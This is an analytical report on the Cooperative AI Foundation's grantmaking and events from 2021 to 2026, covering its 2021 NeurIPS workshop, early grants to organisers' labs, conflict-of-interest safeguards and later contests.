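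Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 for exploratory work or up to $1 million for more ambitious projects, lasting one or two years. The research areas include realistic test environments, the behaviour of large networks of agents, ways to monitor them, and the identity, reputation and commitment systems that let agents deal with one another safely. The last of these is close to the original concern with believable promises in "Open Problems in Cooperative AI". The full $10 million would be more than seven times the £1.03 million that the Foundation recorded in grants for 2024.

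But this is not $10 million of new income for the Foundation. Schmidt Sciences runs the call, and one or more of the partners will pay for each winning project, under the terms in the Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. Neither the announcements nor the terms give each partner's share. The call gives researchers access to other donors, but the Foundation could still depend on Macroscopic as much as before for its own salaries, events and grants. Any money the Foundation puts into the call may also have come from Macroscopic.

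## What the Foundation gave to the 2021 workshop and to workshop organisers

The Foundation began supporting research before it became a registered charity. It sponsored the second Cooperative AI workshop in December 2021. Its first two research grants went to labs led by people who had organised one of the two workshops.

### The workshop of 14 December 2021

The second workshop was another one-day online meeting at NeurIPS, this time with two themes.

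One theme was how to give AI systems a reason to cooperate when their interests partly conflict, as in bargaining. The organisers wanted algorithms that do well for themselves while encouraging others to cooperate, and hoped such systems might eventually help people design better incentives for one another.

The other theme was coordination among agents that already want to cooperate. Such agents still need shared conventions, a common language and a division of labour. The organisers gave the example of zero-shot coordination, in which an agent has to work with a partner it did not train with. According to NeurIPS, they saw this as a "stepping stone" towards full cooperative AI.

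The Foundation has since become less interested in that kind of work. It told applicants in *Research Grants 2025* (2025) that the most important failures occur when agents have different objectives, and that it was much less likely to rate work on fully shared goals as high-impact. Many papers on the coordination theme would have had difficulty winning a grant under those guidelines.

The Cooperative AI Foundation lists 35 accepted papers, nine more than in 2020. They include studies of traffic conflicts, the regulation of social media, and robots that try to regain a person's trust after several mistakes. Four won best-paper awards:

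- *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, by Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues
- *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues
- a paper by Washim Uddin Mondal and colleagues on a mathematical shortcut for training large groups of cooperating agents of different kinds
- *Public Information Representation for Adversarial Team Games*, by Luca Carminati and colleagues

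As in 2020, most of the winners seem to concern agents on the same side.

The organisers also ran a mentorship scheme for junior researchers, meaning those less than three years into a PhD. They paired each one with a senior researcher, who gave feedback on a planned submission by email and in a call. If mentors ran short, people from underrepresented groups had priority. The number of pairs is not public.

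### New organisers and familiar sponsors

None of the nine organisers of the first workshop organised the second. The new organisers were Edward Hughes and Kalesha Bullard of DeepMind, Natasha Jaques of Google Brain and Berkeley, Jakob Foerster of Oxford, and Noam Brown of Facebook AI Research. They invited six speakers from outside the team, whereas two of the five invited speakers in 2020 were also organisers. Among the six, Michael Muthukrishna of the London School of Economics spoke about cultural evolution and Ariel Procaccia of Harvard spoke about randomness in democracy.

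The new team still had close ties to the old one. Hughes had co-written "Open Problems in Cooperative AI", and Jaques had sat on the 2020 panel. Two Foundation trustees were also on the programme. Dafoe, who had moved to DeepMind, joined a panel that Bullard moderated, and Hadfield gave the closing remarks.

People who had organised either workshop co-wrote only five of the 35 papers, and none of the five won an award. Foerster co-wrote two, one of them with Brown. Larson, Graepel and Dafoe each co-wrote one. Dafoe wrote *Normative disagreement as a challenge for Cooperative AI* with Jesse Clifton, who later became a trustee, and others.

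Everyone on the 2021 team except Bullard later became an adviser to the Cooperative AI Foundation. The Foundation lists seven advisers: those four, Conitzer and Larson from the 2020 team, and Joel Leibo, another co-author of "Open Problems".

The workshop was sponsored by the Foundation, DeepMind and the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, a research centre at the University of Toronto that Hadfield then directed. DeepMind had also sponsored the first workshop. None of the three has published the amount it gave, and the Foundation's accounts as a charity start too late to show how much it gave. The sums were probably small, because the meeting was online and the organisers were volunteers. The only documented use of the money is help with registration fees for participants from underrepresented groups, as in 2020.

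### The first two grants

The Foundation's research grants were much larger. In its *Announcements*, the Foundation described its first major grant as $500,000 for the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), a new lab at Carnegie Mellon University under Vincent Conitzer, one of the 2020 organisers. FOCAL aimed to develop game theory for advanced, autonomous AI agents. These agents differ from the human players of ordinary game theory because, for example, someone can copy them or inspect their code.

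CERR, the Foundation's funder, promised FOCAL another $3 million. EA Forum contributors date this commitment to September 2021, three months before the second workshop. Carnegie Mellon University publicised both gifts in February 2022, in *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall*, while Conitzer was still at Duke. He told the university that few independent AI systems interacted with one another yet, but he expected many more to do so.

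CERR's gift was six times as large as the Foundation's and went directly to the university, outside the control of the Foundation's trustees. The two gifts totalled $3.5 million, about as much as all the grants the Foundation recorded in 2023 and 2024 combined.

The other early grant was $200,000 to support Christian Schroeder de Witt, who was joining Foerster's new lab at Oxford as a postdoctoral researcher. He worked mainly on groups of machines that learn together, and he and Foerster both helped write a paper at the 2021 workshop. The choice of researcher looks sound in hindsight, since Schroeder de Witt now leads his own lab at Oxford and has raised more than £3.5 million in research funding, according to the University of Oxford's *Christian Schroeder de Witt*.

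The two grants add up to $700,000, about six times the £91,509 that the Foundation recorded as its spending for July to December 2022. Only £12,750 of that spending went on grants, so most of the $700,000 must fall in other periods.

For 2023, the Cooperative AI Foundation recorded £308,855 in grant funding to Carnegie Mellon. At the exchange rate it used that year for a $500,000 grant to Stanford, this is just under $400,000, or nearly four-fifths of the FOCAL grant. Since the Foundation records unconditional grants when it offers them, the late date suggests that this part was conditional. The Foundation probably recorded most of the rest before July 2022.

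The Oxford grant is harder to trace. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) lists it as £166,370 for 2021 to 2023, but did not name Oxford as a recipient in its accounts for 2023 or 2024. The most likely explanation is that the Foundation paid or recorded the grant in the year to June 2022. CERR could instead have paid Oxford directly, as it did Carnegie Mellon, but there is no evidence of this.

### A small field or a closed circle

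Neither grant seems to have come from an open competition. The Foundation told researchers on the page announcing the grants that it could not yet accept applications, though it might make smaller grants in urgent or exceptional cases. It did not explain how it had chosen Conitzer and Schroeder de Witt. Four of its five trustees had organised the first workshop with Conitzer about a year earlier.

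By the end of 2024 the Foundation listed twelve grants, and five of them went to projects whose leaders included an organiser or invited speaker from one of the workshops.

| Recipients | Tie to the workshops | Amount | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent Conitzer | Organiser, 2020 | $500,000 | 2021–2025 |
| Jakob Foerster and Christian Schroeder de Witt | Foerster: organiser, 2021 | £166,370 | 2021–2023 |
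| Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine | Jaques: panellist, 2020; organiser, 2021 | $450,000 | 2023–2025 |
| Ariel Procaccia | Invited speaker, 2021 | $233,264 | 2024–2025 |
| Tobias Gerstenberg and Dorsa Sadigh | Sadigh: invited speaker, 2021 | $500,000 | 2024–2025 |

At 2023 exchange rates, these five grants make up about 60 per cent of the money on the list. The three that involve organisers make up a little over a third.

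An invited talk is a weak tie, and Procaccia and Sadigh were established researchers whom almost any funder in this area might have supported. The three grants to organisers raise a stronger question about whether ties influenced funding, because those people had worked with the trustees or had run an event that the Foundation sponsored. All three have since become advisers.

The best defence is that few people were qualified. In 2024, when anyone could apply, the Foundation received just over 350 applications and funded three. Cecilia Elena Tilli, who ran the programme, wrote in the Foundation's *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* (2024) that a large majority of the applications were out of scope and that the Foundation had awarded less than half of its grant budget. She attributed this partly to the Foundation's failure to explain what it wanted. Even so, the Foundation would probably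 have found fewer good proposals in 2021, when the field's name was only a year old.

Scarcity explains why a new funder would end up supporting people its trustees knew. But without an open call, the trustees could not know whether better candidates would have applied.

The Foundation has since funded a wider group of people. None of the five grants it described the following July went to an organiser or invited speaker from either workshop (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025). The recipients included a peace researcher at Uppsala University, who was studying how to measure an AI system's ability to coerce, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

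But another of the five, worth £74,344, went to a researcher at CLR, so there the overlap is with the funder's circle.

The Foundation's PhD fellows also include students of workshop organisers, with one of Conitzer's students at FOCAL a 2025 fellow and one of Foerster's at Oxford a 2026 fellow. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field with few supervisors. The fellowship is also competitive, with 150 applications for 16 places in the first round.

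### The safeguards and their dates

Every safeguard with a known date came after the first two grants. The Charity Commission lists a policy on conflicting interests and a separate one on trustees' conflicts of interest, but does not say when the Foundation adopted them. The Foundation registered as a charity in December 2022, a year after the second workshop.

The trustees' approval limits of £200,000 and later £50,000 come from the 2023 and 2024 accounts. If the £200,000 limit had applied in 2021, the FOCAL grant would have needed the trustees' approval, but the Oxford grant would not. A trustee vote would have been a limited check on a grant to Conitzer, because most trustees had worked with him on the workshop.

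Outside review became more formal in 2024. Staff first chose which applications to send to external reviewers, and a committee of advisers then made recommendations to the trustees. The Foundation used advisers partly to reduce the bias that can arise when very few people make the decisions. After two rounds, it also let the committee overrule the staff's early choices, in response to feedback from the trustees.

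Tilli acknowledged that grantmaking was not the advisers' main job, that their attention varied, and that nobody was directly accountable for the decisions. From 2025 the Foundation therefore made its staff responsible for final recommendations. Advisers would check the shortlist and the proposed awards, and could add their own recommendations. Tilli's reasons were consistency and accountability, and she did not mention conflicts of interest. But the change also reduced the power of the advisers, who as a group had close ties to many likely applicants.

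The Foundation addressed conflicts of interest more directly in its rules for 2025. It allowed advisers, affiliates and contractors to apply for grants, and promised that external reviewers would "play an important role" in judging those applications. How well this works depends on the reviewers, many of whom will know the applicants because the field is small. The Foundation does not tell applicants who reviewed their work.

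### Conference events after 2021

In 2021 the Cooperative AI Foundation wrote that it intended "to continue to organize workshops at major machine learning conferences", and named NeurIPS and three others. The sentence is still on its website, but its *Events* page lists only two such workshops, those of 2020 and 2021. The Foundation returned to NeurIPS with contests, and held most of its other events on its own.

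| Year | At NeurIPS | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None listed | Online seminars |
| 2023 | Melting Pot contest | Workshop on AI for institutions (about 25 people), retreat (about 30), summer school (about 50) |
| 2024 | Concordia contest | Retreat (38), summer school (46) |
| 2025 | None listed | Online seminars, retreat, summer school (more than 65) |
| 2026 | None listed | Online seminars, summer school, workshop on AI and democracy |

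The contests tested agents on the themes of the 2021 workshop. Melting Pot is a set of simulated worlds in which several agents learn by trial and reward. Contestants in the Melting Pot contest had to build agents that pursued their own goals but could cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The Foundation ran the contest with Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and supported the work at MIT with a grant of $134,175. The contest drew 672 submissions from 117 teams, who competed for $10,000 in prizes.

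For the 2024 contest, agents based on language models met in text-based worlds that resemble tabletop role-playing games. The Cooperative AI Foundation counted 878 submissions from 197 participants. Only 15 did better than the best baseline agent, so the contest was more successful at attracting people than at producing more cooperative agents. Attracting people was the main goal, because the Foundation wanted to build a community of researchers interested in cooperation between language models.

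The seminars were less regular than the table might suggest. The Cooperative AI Foundation's list of past talks shows none between May 2022 and June 2025. The seminars are now monthly.

In its 2024 accounts, the Foundation still planned to connect leading researchers by "hosting events at major AI conferences". But as of September 2026, it had announced no new workshop or contest on its blog for a machine-learning conference in 2025 or 2026. The 2026 workshop on democracy was a separate event that it hosted with the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies.

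A lack of money is unlikely to be the reason. The Foundation spent £249,931 on events in 2024, up from £148,313 the year before, and a conference workshop with volunteer organisers costs little. Running its own events gives the Foundation more control over who attends. It invites senior researchers to each retreat based on that year's aims, and designs the summer schools mainly for people who are new to the field. An advantage of a conference workshop is that anyone can submit a paper, so the organisers see work from people they have never met.
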